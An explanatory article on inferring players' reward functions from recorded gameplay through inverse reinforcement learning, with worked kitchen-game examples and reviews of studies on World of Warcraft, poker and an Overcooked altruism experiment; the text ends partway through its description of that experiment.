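# Inferring What Players Want from How They Play: Reward Inference from Human Gameplay

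## What it means to infer a reward from play

Reward inference from gameplay is the attempt to work out what a player values from a record of what the player did. The record might cover a few minutes of a two-person cooking game or three years of an online world. It contains the player's moves but not the preferences behind them, so those have to be inferred by assuming how the player makes choices and working out which preferences would lead one to expect those moves. The technical version of this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. It works back from behaviour to a reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and trains a program by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible.

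### The parts of a game

Inferring a reward requires a description of the game precise enough to calculate with. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents as the common framework for work on this problem in both economics and machine learning.

In a cooking game set in a small grid kitchen, two players fetch onions, drop them in a pot and deliver soup for points. A state describes the whole kitchen, including where both players stand, what each one holds and how full the pot is. The actions are the things a player can do in a state, such as stepping left or putting an onion down. A transition rule, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For each player, this probability depends on both the physics of the kitchen and what the partner does in the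 meantime. Chess works the same way, as Rawat and Rust point out, because the next position depends on the opponent's reply. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

A player's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that they take action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions, and these trajectories are the raw data for reward inference.

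The reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each situation or action, standing for how much the player values it. Players look ahead, so what matters to them is a total over time, in which later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a soup worth 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, today. The value of an action then adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best play that can follow:

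Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the best action in the next state)

Someone watching a player can easily confuse reward with value. Picking up an onion may carry no reward and still have a high value, because it leads to the reward for soup. An observer who sees a player repeatedly run for the onions should therefore not conclude that the player likes onions.

All but the smallest games have too many states to list a separate reward for each. Researchers therefore describe a state by its features, which are measurable properties such as "the other player has an onion" or "soup is on the counter", and define the reward as a weighted sum of these features. Inferring the reward then means finding the weights.

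Most games have their own reward function, the score. In chess, it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But a player may not be pursuing the official score. People play to win, but also to spend an evening with a friend or to explore the game's world. The reward function a player actually pursues is called the latent reward. It isn't recorded anywhere in the gameplay data, so it has to be inferred.

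World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, shows that a player's reward can differ from the game's score. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) used a log that recorded the locations of more than 70,000 players every ten minutes for about three years. They treated each move to another zone of the map, or each decision to stay put, as an action. A character's level is the closest thing the game has to a score, but speed of levelling was only one of the five features in their model. For the player community as a whole, they inferred a weight of 0.40 on speed of levelling, 0.21 on time spent in the current guild (a standing group of players), 0.16 on recent visits to zones built for team play, 0.12 on how long and how regularly the player had been logging in, and 0.10 on visits to places where players fight each other.

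They then used the weights to predict which zone players would go to next. A model that assumed players care only about levelling was right 45.9% of the time, while the model with all five weights was right 56.5% of the time. Players often had dozens of zones to choose from, so both figures are respectable, and the gap between them is decent evidence that players want something besides levels. The weights themselves need more cautious interpretation because each one depends on the units of its feature. Counting guild time in weeks instead of days would change the weights even if the players stayed the same.

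### Copying the moves, or asking what they are for

A simpler way to use recorded play is to imitate it, which means learning to reproduce a player's actions without inferring any reward. An imitator fits a policy to pairs of states and actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes imitation as addressing "how" an expert solves a task, while IRL addresses "why".

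The difference between imitating a player and inferring their reward starts to matter when the game changes. Suppose the pot stands to the left of the onion crate, and a player at the crate with an onion always walks left. An imitator learns to do the same. If a designer then moves the pot to the right, the imitator still walks left and reaches a bare wall. The player still wants soup, so someone who had inferred that reward could combine it with the new kitchen's transition rule and solve again for the best policy, which is now to go right.

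Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran a similar experiment in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A point had to reach a goal in a small maze, where the way round the wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test. The demonstrations came from a program trained on the true reward rather than from people, so human error could not affect the result. The copied policy failed in the altered maze, where the wall blocked the old route. A policy trained from scratch on the inferred reward reached the goal by the new route.

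That success held only when Fu and colleagues restricted the inferred reward to depend on the state alone. When they let it depend on the action as well, the retrained policy headed for the blocked route, just as the copy had. A reward on actions can take the form "going left here is good", which restates the old policy as a reward. Such a reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information about the goal.

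Fu and colleagues' second test changed the body instead of the maze. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then they shrank and disabled two of its legs. The copied policy, nearly optimal on the healthy ant, scored −58.8 and did not move forward. Training on the state-only inferred reward produced a new crawling gait and a score of 130.3. Training directly on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward transferred in part but yielded less than half of the achievable score. *OPIRL* (2021) uses the same set-ups with a different algorithm and also finds that copied policies fail after a change, which it attributes to overfitting to the training environment.

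So a correct reward function still describes what the player wants when the layout changes, but one that merely fits the recorded play may not. Much of the work in this field goes into telling the two apart.

Imitation is hard to beat when the task doesn't change. On standard control tasks with no transfer, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between their method and a leading imitation method. Wang and colleagues did report a large gap on World of Warcraft, where direct imitation predicted only 31.0% of moves. But their imitator was a fairly simple classifier, and their own method's accuracy dropped to 29.5% when they replaced its deep network with a linear one. The gap may therefore be due more to the difference in networks than to inferring rewards.

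Imitation also requires fewer assumptions than reward inference, since it need not assume that the player's actions are good or aimed at anything. Reward inference requires a theory of how players' desires lead to their actions. If that theory is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too, no matter how much play there is to learn from.

### Where the idea came from

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning under that name in a 1998 conference paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named two uses for them, teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out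 what a natural system is optimising. The study of human players falls under the second use. Even assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal, they found that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy.

Economists had reached the same problem eleven years before Russell's paper. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher had to decide, for each bus, whether to replace the engine, at an average cost of about $8,000, or wait and risk a breakdown on the road. Rust took ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records for 104 buses and looked for the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions the best available ones. Those costs included the customer goodwill lost in a breakdown, which no ledger records. Rust lacked the data to separate goodwill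 from ordinary running costs, so he estimated them together. In a footnote, he describes the exercise as solving the "inverse" problem, working backwards from decisions to the objective.

The economists had the same motive as in the moved-pot example, but on a larger scale. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, at rates that hardly varied. Past behaviour alone could not show what a tax cut would do, because there had been no similar cut to observe. A model of what car owners want could be solved again under the new tax to predict what they would do. Their survey treats the two traditions as having converged on much the same mathematics, and the most important piece the traditions share is a formula for how people choose.

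### Better actions more often

A perfectly rational player with a fixed reward function would choose the same action every time the same state came up, unless actions were exactly tied for best, but real players vary. If the theory allowed no variation, a single odd move would rule out every sensible reward function, leaving only useless ones, such as a reward of zero for everything.

The standard repair is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The player chooses better actions more often, but not always, with probabilities

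P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in the state. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the player picks the better action. At β = 0 the player chooses at random. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Readers who go on to the economics should know that Rawat and Rust use the letter β for the discount factor and write the noise as σ, which is 1/β in the notation above.

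Only differences in value matter in this formula, so adding 10 to the value of every action leaves the probabilities unchanged. When there are two actions, the odds of a player choosing one over the other are exp(β × the difference between their values). With β = 1, a player takes an action that is better by 1 about 2.7 times as often as the alternative, or 73% of the time. Players therefore make small mistakes more often than large ones, which seems roughly right for people as a first guess.

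The two traditions derive the formula differently. In the economists' version, the player never makes mistakes. Each action has some extra appeal that the player can feel but the observer cannot see, and the player picks the action with the highest total. If these hidden extras follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Type 1 extreme value, or Gumbel, distribution), averaging over them gives exactly the expression above. In the machine-learning version, the player's objective instead includes a bonus for keeping the policy spread out over several actions, and the policy that maximises reward plus bonus has the same form. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about spreading out their choices for its own sake. Many users of the formula assume neither explanation and treat the noise as mistakes. The probabilities are identical in every case, so the formula can't distinguish a mistake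 from an unusual move made for a good private reason.

### One onion, shared one time in five

Now reduce the kitchen to a single decision. A player holds an onion and can either cook it, which is worth 1 to the player, or pass it to the other player, which is worth w. The round ends there, so there is no future to discount and the value of each action is just its reward. An observer wants to know w. A positive w would mean that the player gets something out of helping. (Researchers have used a full cooking game of this kind to measure altruism.)

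With two actions the noisy-rationality formula shrinks to

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − w)))

Suppose the player shares one time in five, over enough rounds that luck in the sample is no concern. Setting P(share) to 0.2 gives 1 + exp(β(1 − w)) = 5, so exp(β(1 − w)) = 4, and

β(1 − w) = ln 4 = 1.386

The data give one equation with two unknowns, β and w, so the observer has to get β from another source. If β = 1, then 1 − w = 1.386 and w = −0.386, so the player seems to dislike helping.

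This may look like a harsh verdict on someone who gave away a fifth of their onions. It follows from what the formula predicts for other values of w when β = 1:

| Worth of passing the onion (w) | Predicted rate of sharing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | 27% |
| −0.386 | 20% |
| −1 | 12% |

A player who got nothing out of helping would still pass the onion 27% of the time, through noise alone. The observed player passes it less often than that, and with β held at 1, the formula can explain the lower rate only if the player dislikes passing it.

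The inferred number, unlike a copy of the behaviour, can be used to predict how the player will respond when the game's rewards change. Suppose the designer halves the worth of a cooked onion, from 1 to 0.5. An imitator that learned "share 20% of the time" would still predict 20%. With w = −0.386, the gap between the two actions narrows to 0.886, and the predicted rate of sharing rises to 29%. If the player then shares 29% of the time, that counts in favour of the inference.

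Until someone runs that kind of test, "dislikes helping" is one of several interpretations of the 20%. Wang and colleagues had the same problem in World of Warcraft, where some players spend hundreds of hours on solo quests and hardly gain a level. Those players may love the quests, or they may not know a faster way to level up, and Wang and colleagues concede that their model has difficulty separating the two explanations.

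Keeping the onion has at least as many possible explanations. The player may have no feelings about the partner and simply enjoy cooking, or may hate walking across the kitchen. Those are different reward functions that produce the same moves. The player may want to share but keep heading for the pot out of habit. The player may believe that the partner already has an onion, or may be responding to a partner who let the last three go to waste. Or the recorded rounds may all come from the last seconds of a level, when there was hardly time to hand anything over.

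## How a reward function is computed from recorded play

For a single decision about a single onion, a logarithm is enough to compute the reward from the behaviour. Most games have many linked decisions, and the value of each one depends on what the player does afterwards. Researchers therefore usually guess a reward, work out how someone with that reward would play, compare the result with the recorded play, then adjust the guess and repeat. The best-known version of this method is maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and revised in 2010.

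### Guess, solve, compare, correct

This version of the kitchen example adds one step. A player holding an onion at the pot can either cook it, which ends the round, or walk to a counter. At the counter, the player can pass the onion to the partner or leave it there, and either choice ends the round. In an observer's 100 recorded rounds, the player cooked the onion in 55, passed it in 40, and left it on the counter in 5.

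The reward has two features, "soup" and "partner gets an onion", and the observer is trying to infer their weights. Leaving the onion counts as 0. The rounds are short enough to ignore discounting, and β is 1 for now.

The first guess sets both weights to 0. To find the policy that this guess implies, the observer starts at the end of the game and works backwards. A noisy player doesn't always take the best action at the counter, so the value of standing there is not simply the value of the best action. It is a "soft" maximum:

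V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

With two actions worth 0 each, this gives ln 2, or 0.69. At the pot, cooking is worth 0 and walking is worth 0.69, so the noisy-rationality formula gives a two-thirds chance of walking.

Next the observer runs the policy forwards to see how often each thing happens. Under the first guess, each of the three endings comes up a third of the time. Real players made soup in 55% of rounds and passed in 40%, so both weights are too low. The correction is

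new weight = old weight + step size × (feature's frequency in the record − its predicted frequency)

With a step size of 4, the soup weight rises by 4 × (0.55 − 0.33), or 0.87, and the passing weight by 4 × (0.40 − 0.33), or 0.27. The procedure then repeats with the new weights.

| Guess | Soup weight | Passing weight | Cooks | Passes | Leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
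| 2 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.34 | 0.92 | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Limit | 2.40 | 2.08 | 55% | 40% | 5% |

At the second guess, the predicted frequency of passing falls even though its weight has gone up, because the soup weight has gone up more. But after enough rounds of correction, the predicted frequencies match the recorded ones and the weights stop changing.

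The difference in frequencies is the right correction because it is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which points in the direction that makes the recorded play more probable. Write θ for the weights and φ(τ) for the number of times each feature occurs in a trajectory τ. In a game without chance events, and with β = 1, the probability of a trajectory is exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z, where Z adds up the same expression over every possible trajectory. Its logarithm is θ·φ(τ) − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z is the average feature count that the policy itself produces. So, per round,

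gradient = (average feature counts in the record) − (expected feature counts under the policy for θ)

The same gradient holds when dice or other players affect what happens, as long as the observer computes values with the soft backward pass. Ziebart's original version treated the environment's randomness as part of the player's own, which Rawat and Rust describe as a bias towards risk-seeking. The 2010 revision removed this bias.

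The name comes from another way to derive the same result. Many policies would reproduce the recorded feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its choices most widely, because it assumes the least beyond what the data require. This is the softmax policy, and its reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match to the recorded counts.

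Under the final weights, passing an onion is worth 2.08/2.40, or 87%, of a soup. If a soup counts as 1, then β is 2.40. With only two actions, the observer could not separate β from the value of passing. Here the third ending provides the missing equation, but only because the observer assumed that leaving the onion is worth nothing. The 87% is wrong if the player left the onion for the partner to pick up.

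Checking whether the procedure finds the right weights requires simulated players, whose true weights are known in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses two simulations for this. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people at all costs). The researchers first trained a neural network for each value on 10,000 pairs of trajectories, each pair labelled with how much better one trajectory served that value. They then ran the maximum-entropy loop to estimate a given firefighter's weights. For a firefighter with true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the estimates were 0.401 and 0.601.

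In their other simulation, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to how much they cared about fuel, comfort and travel time. The loop recovered these weights less accurately. For one driver, it returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 when the true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so quite different weights can lead to the same choices, and the inferred weights still produced practically the same routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also computed the visit frequencies from the simulated agents' actual policies instead of estimating them from a sample of trips. This gave the loop an advantage, because no observer of real players has access to their policies.

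### The same formula in economics

Rust used the same kind of loop to estimate the costs behind Harold Zurcher's engine replacements, with an outer search over candidate costs and an inner step that solves the decision problem for each one. Economists call the noisy-rationality formula the logit model and write 1/σ in place of β, while machine-learning researchers call it softmax. The two fields might still compute Q differently, since machine-learning researchers count a bonus for spread-out choices in the player's future and economists count the hidden extras.

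The bonus and the extras turn out to be the same quantity. A player who picks the action with the highest total will tend to pick actions whose hidden extra happens to be large, and an action that is usually unattractive needs an especially large extra to win. For Gumbel-distributed extras with an average of zero, the average extra on an action, on the occasions when the player chooses it, is exactly −σ ln P(a | s). Averaging over all the actions gives

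−σ Σ P(a | s) ln P(a | s)

which is σ times the entropy of the policy, the very bonus that machine-learning researchers add. The values of all states therefore agree, and so do the Qs. This also accounts for the odd 0.69 at the counter, where a choice between two worthless actions seemed to be worth something. On any given day one of the two will have a little extra appeal, and the player gets to take that one.

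The slow part of the loop is solving the game again for every guess. One standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the work by eight. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published a way to avoid these repeated solutions. The observer doesn't need to calculate how the player will behave later in the game, because the record already shows it.

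The method has two steps, and the kitchen is small enough to do both by hand. The first step estimates the policy by counting. Players walked to the counter in 45 of 100 rounds and passed the onion in 40 of those 45, or 89%.

The second step finds the weights under which this policy makes sense. At the counter, the odds of passing over leaving are 8 to 1. Leaving is worth 0, so passing is worth ln 8, or 2.08. At the pot, walking leads on average to 0.89 passes, plus an average hidden extra at the counter of 0.35 (the entropy of an 89–11 split). Walking is therefore worth 0.89 × 2.08 + 0.35, or 2.20. The odds of cooking over walking are 55 to 45, so soup is worth ln(55/45), or 0.20, more than walking, for a total of 2.40. The loop was approaching these same weights, but this step finds them without guessing.

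In a larger game, the observer solves one set of linear equations for each feature and one more for the hidden extras, then fits the weights with an ordinary logit regression. Because the policy is estimated by counting recorded choices, it is unreliable where there are few to count. If only three of the recorded rounds had reached the counter, the error in the estimated policy there would carry over into the weights. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 how to reduce this error. They use the fitted reward to compute a better policy, put that policy back into the second step, and repeat. If the process converges, it gives the same estimate as the full loop.

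Online games produce plentiful records, but nobody can write down their transition rule. Rawat and Rust describe recent two-step methods that don't need the rule and learn directly from the recorded transitions. These methods still assume that players' expectations about what happens next are correct, which is probably unrealistic for players in their first week of a new game.

### A range of rewards instead of one

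The loop returns a single set of weights, and those weights look equally definite whether they come from five rounds or five thousand. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives a probability to every candidate reward instead. It starts from a prior, P(r), which says how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen the play, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

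P(r | play) ∝ P(play | r) × P(r)

Suppose an observer looks only at the choice at the counter, with β = 1, and considers just two equally likely kinds of player. A player who values passing at 1 would pass 73% of the time, and an indifferent player 50%. After five visits with four passes, the probability that the player values passing is 71%, which still leaves a 29% chance of indifference. After 45 visits with 40 passes, the chance of indifference is below one in 100,000.

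Ramachandran and Amir used the softmax formula with a different Q. Their model assumes that players plan as if they will make every later choice perfectly, but can slip when they act. The value of being at the counter is therefore the value of the best action there, with no allowance for noise or hidden extras. Fitting this model to the same 100 rounds gives a soup weight of 2.28 instead of 2.40, and puts passing at 91% of a soup instead of 87%. These differences come only from the assumption about how players look ahead, and they are small because the game is only two moves long.

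Computing the whole distribution is hard. Ramachandran and Amir wandered at random through the space of reward functions, spending more time on the probable ones, and had to solve the game over and over along the way. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working in the opposite direction. Getting from a reward to its Q-values means solving a game, but getting from Q-values to the reward takes one subtraction:

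r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of the best action in the next state)

The method trains a neural network to describe a distribution over Q-values, approximates it with normal distributions, and derives the distribution over rewards from that approximation.

A test of the method used 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, with a known reward on every square. The demonstrators were programs, which provided only five walks of five steps in each world. The method's 90% ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time, so its stated uncertainty was accurate. An earlier fast method's ranges contained it only 52% of the time. But the programs chose their moves by the same noisy-rationality formula that the method uses, so the test shows that the computation works, but not whether the formula fits people.

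Bajgar and colleagues then trained their method on two Atari games, using only the screen pixels from 20 recorded games played by a program. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a leading imitation method. It was also much better at giving sensible probabilities to moves it had not seen. They did not compare the inferred rewards with the games' own scoring, so the Atari results are evidence only of good play and good prediction.

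### Letting a classifier supply the reward

The basic loop can't simply be scaled up to Atari games. In the usual format, a single state consists of 28,224 numbers, so there are far too many possible states to list. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues used in their maze and ant experiments, replaces the exact calculations with two neural networks trained against each other.

One network is a policy that plays the game. The other, called the discriminator, looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the recorded player and not from the policy. It has a particular form:

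D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π is the policy's probability of the action, which is known, and the discriminator has to learn f. Training raises f where the recorded player goes more often than the policy does, and lowers it where the player goes less often. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy with f as its reward, and the two steps alternate. This is still the loop of guess, solve, compare and correct, but it uses sampled play instead of exact visit counts, so it doesn't require knowing the transition rule.

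Once the policy matches the recorded player perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than chance. D is then ½ everywhere, so the formula gives f(s, a) = ln π(a | s), an end point that Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) note in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. The discriminator has therefore learned how likely each move is in its own situation. In the kitchen, f would be ln 0.55, or −0.60, for cooking at the pot and ln 0.89, or −0.12, for passing at the counter. Reading these numbers as preferences would suggest that the player prefers passing to soup, when the player's actual weights are the other way round.

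Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ × h(s′) − h(s)

The function h can capture the value of being in a good position, which leaves g as the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and the game has no chance events, g provably equals that reward up to a constant. Many games don't meet these conditions, and for them the split between g and h is only approximate.

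Tucker and colleagues tested the adversarial method on two video games, using eight trajectories for each from a program trained on the game's real score. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, their best versions played about as well as the demonstrator. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, a minimally adapted version of Fu and colleagues' algorithm scored zero. With a larger training set for the discriminator, the policy learned to accelerate and stay on the road but kept hitting other cars. It scored some points, while the demonstrator scored over 400.

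The difficulty arose partly because the discriminator had too few examples and memorised them, so it provided little useful training signal for the policy. Tucker and colleagues measured success by the resulting policy's score, so even the good result on Catcher is only evidence that the policy played well. It doesn't establish that the network had learned that catching a block earns a point and dropping one loses a point.

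### Records of human players

Programs are convenient demonstrators because researchers can compare the inferred reward with the program's known one. Human players' rewards aren't known, so researchers have to judge the inferred reward by what it can be used for.

In 2011, Tastan and Sukthankar made an early attempt in *Learning Policies for First Person Shooter Games Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They suspected that computer opponents seem inhuman because these opponents value situations differently from people. People will, for instance, chase an enemy for the thrill while nearly dead. The researchers recorded expert players of the shooting game Unreal Tournament, including 45 minutes of combat. They reduced combat to 12 states, each combining the player's health with the distance to the enemy, and four actions: shoot, move, do both or stand still.

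Their method came from Ng and Russell and predates the maximum-entropy loop. It searches for rewards under which the expert's usual action in each state beats the next best action by as much as possible, with a penalty on large rewards. This is a linear program, which standard software solves in seconds. The method doesn't really account for noise, since it takes the expert's most frequent action as the right one and discards the rest. But it is closer to the later methods than it looks. Ramachandran and Amir showed that it finds the most probable reward under a Bayesian prior that expects most rewards to be zero.

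Thirteen people then fought the resulting bot and a standard one, believing that one of the two was human. Eleven rated the learned bot human-like overall, and five rated the standard bot human-like. When they watched a recording of the two bots fighting each other, the counts were nine and seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the learned bot's success also came from its aim, which, including its human-sized errors, was based on a curve fitted directly to the experts' shots, with no reward involved. The study therefore shows that a bot partly using inferred rewards can play convincingly, but it provides little evidence about whether those rewards were the experts' own.

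The World of Warcraft study had far more data and came closer to measuring what players want. Wang and colleagues first trained five networks, each estimating the value of a move to a player who cared about only one of the five motives. They also used a linear program, in this case to find the mixture of motives that gave the recorded moves the highest value relative to the alternatives. The program allowed a recorded move to have a lower value than an alternative, but applied a penalty each time this happened.

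Adding up five separate values is a shortcut that can introduce errors, because the best plan for levelling and the best plan for guild life may conflict, and a player can't follow both at once. Wang and colleagues retrained a network on the combined reward before making predictions, but the weights still come from the summed values.

The weights carry some information. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to them lowered prediction accuracy by four percentage points. The weights also differ between groups in believable ways. Players below level 50 put more weight on levelling, and priests, whose spells mostly help teammates, put more weight on relationships than warriors. Guild members also put more weight on relationships than players outside guilds, but this difference is less informative because the relationship feature is defined as time spent in the current guild.

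In November 2008 an update raised the game's maximum level from 70 to 80, and the inferred weight on levelling climbed steeply. Wang and colleagues treat this as a rise in motivation, but it could also have come from players at level 70 who had wanted to advance all along and had no levels left to gain.

In poker, at least the official reward is obvious. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) used over a million recorded decisions from online games of two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The players were strong amateurs and professionals, including a world champion. Players don't show their cards when they fold, so the data contain no usable examples of folding, one of the most important decisions in the game.

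A poker hand pays out only at the end, so a learning program gets very little feedback while playing it. Silue and colleagues hoped that a reward inferred from expert play would give useful feedback at every decision. The ordinary adversarial method did this badly, so they also trained the policy to copy recorded actions directly. In addition, they added noise to the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator, so that it would continue to receive examples of bad play as well as good.

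They then trained new bots on the inferred rewards alone and matched them against a bot trained on winnings. Poker results are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, and professionals regard 50 as a sizeable margin. The bot trained on the hybrid method's reward won 96 per hand, while the one trained on the ordinary adversarial reward lost 693. The difference between the two inferred rewards is very large, although the opponent was not strong, because these bots learned by playing against one that acted at random.

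The winning reward is a useful training signal distilled from human play, but it may not describe what those humans valued. Silue and colleagues had to let it depend on the action as well as the state, because splitting it into g and h requires knowing the next state, which their data did not reliably provide. Such a reward tends towards the logarithm of the experts' policy, and they acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to transfer to a changed game. A bot could learn from it that experts raise with a certain hand, but the reward does not show whether they were playing for the money, the ranking or the pleasure of bluffing.

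## An experiment that learned altruism from a cooking game

The kitchen in the earlier examples is a simplified version of one that real people played in. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recorded 300 people playing an online cooking game and inferred a reward function for each of two groups of players. They then used those functions in kitchens the players had never seen, and in a task about giving away money. These reward functions therefore had to carry over to a different activity, whereas the poker bots in the previous section learned from an inferred reward but still played poker. Carrying over in this way is the main thing a reward function is supposed to be good for.

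The idea came from research on children. Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, reports that two of the team's psychologists, Andrew Meltzoff and Rodolfo Cortes Barragan, had found signs of altruism in children as young as 19 months, and that parenting beliefs and cultural background were key influences. Meltzoff wondered whether a program could similarly learn a community's values by watching. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more inclined to put the group first than White Americans, so the team expected Latino players to share more.

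### Two kitchens and a bridge

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial game in which players prepare meals against the clock. A counter splits the room into two kitchens with one chef in each. A chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, filling a bowl with the soup and delivering it. A round lasts 60 seconds. The chefs have separate scores, which both stay on the screen.

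In the left kitchen, the onions are close to the stove, while the chef in the right kitchen has to walk much further for each one. The left chef can leave an onion for the right chef on one square of the counter, called the "cooperation bridge". This saves the right chef the walk, but it earns the left chef nothing and takes time the left chef could have spent making another soup.

Each participant played three rounds with a bot they believed was a human player. In rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easy kitchen. Whenever the bot walked past the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared there as a call for help. In round 2, they swapped sides. The bot left onions on the bridge for a random half of the participants and kept every onion for itself when playing with the other half.

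The participants were US adults from three recruitment websites, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each received a flat $2 for about ten minutes, regardless of how many soups they made.

### What the players did

In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. If the two groups were alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tries.

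The gap is small, though, compared with the differences within each group. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, both larger than the averages, which suggests that many players shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. These figures imply that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, so knowing a player's group helps very little in predicting what that player will do.

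The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in round 1, so the evidence for a group difference comes from one minute of play per person. The groups may still have differed in round 3, but by too little to detect.

Round 2 had a clearer effect. Participants who received onions from the bot shared about twice as many per soup in round 3 as they had in round 1, while those with the selfish bot hardly changed. Because Oliveira and colleagues assigned the bots at random, the help must have caused the rise. Both groups had also just spent a minute in the worse kitchen, so experiencing the long walk was not enough to make people more generous.

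The cause could still be gratitude, a sense of owing something, or learning. Before the game began, players had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but they did not have to show that they could pass an onion. Some may have learned from the generous bot how the bridge worked, or that using it was normal. Oliveira and colleagues compare the change to "behavioral accommodation", in which people adjust their behaviour to that of others, a term that covers several of these explanations.

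Trafton (2026), in *Would you return a favor?*, reports experiments at MIT in which people generally returned favours only when the two had equal status or didn't know each other's status. When status differed, typically one person did the giving, who could be the one with higher or lower status. An anonymous chef has no known status, so the doubling fits this pattern. It might not have appeared if players had thought the other chef was their boss.

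This makes it harder to say what reward the players had. The people, kitchen and scoring rule were the same, but one minute with a generous partner changed the players' sharing by an amount comparable to the gap between the groups. An observer who used only round 3 would infer much more altruism than one who used only round 1. The players' reward function may have changed, or it may have always included something like "give more to those who give to you". In the second case, the observer's description of the state is incomplete, because a snapshot of the kitchen doesn't show who helped whom a minute ago.

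Oliveira and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inferring rewards from round 1 alone. Their reward functions therefore describe players who had not yet seen whether the other chef would help them.

### From onion runs to a reward function

The researchers first cut each player's round into short trajectories, or traces. A trace begins when the player picks up an onion and ends when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. The researchers deleted the moments when the player stood still, which also removed any sign of hesitation. This left 2,958 traces, of which 476 (16%) ended at the bridge.

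That 16% is hard to reconcile with the averages above. It amounts to 0.19 onions shared for every onion cooked. A soup takes three onions, so sharing 0.14 to 0.24 onions per soup should come to only about 0.06 per onion cooked. An average over players can differ from a pooled count, but a threefold difference is large, and Oliveira and colleagues don't explain it. The discrepancy doesn't affect which group shared more, but it leaves some doubt about how much sharing the reward functions had to reproduce.

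They described each state with nine features, written as 18 numbers:

- the player's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove (six numbers)
- the direction the player is facing (four)
- how far the player has got along the shortest route to the stove with an onion in hand (four)
- whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the player has an onion, and whether the other chef has one (four)

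The list omits the score, the time left and the call for help, so the inference can't distinguish a player who offers onions unprompted from one who gives in when the exclamation mark appears.

The 18 numbers go into a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, which outputs one reward for the state. Oliveira and colleagues trained it with the maximum-entropy loop, using a reinforcement-learning program to play the kitchen under each guess at the reward. They did this separately for four sets of traces: the Latino players', the White players', all those that ended at the bridge, and all those that ended at the pot. The last two sets gave them a fully altruistic program and a non-altruistic one as reference points.

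A network with thousands of adjustable weights is difficult to interpret directly, so they summarised each reward function with a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = (average reward per step on a sharing run) / (average reward per step on a cooking run)

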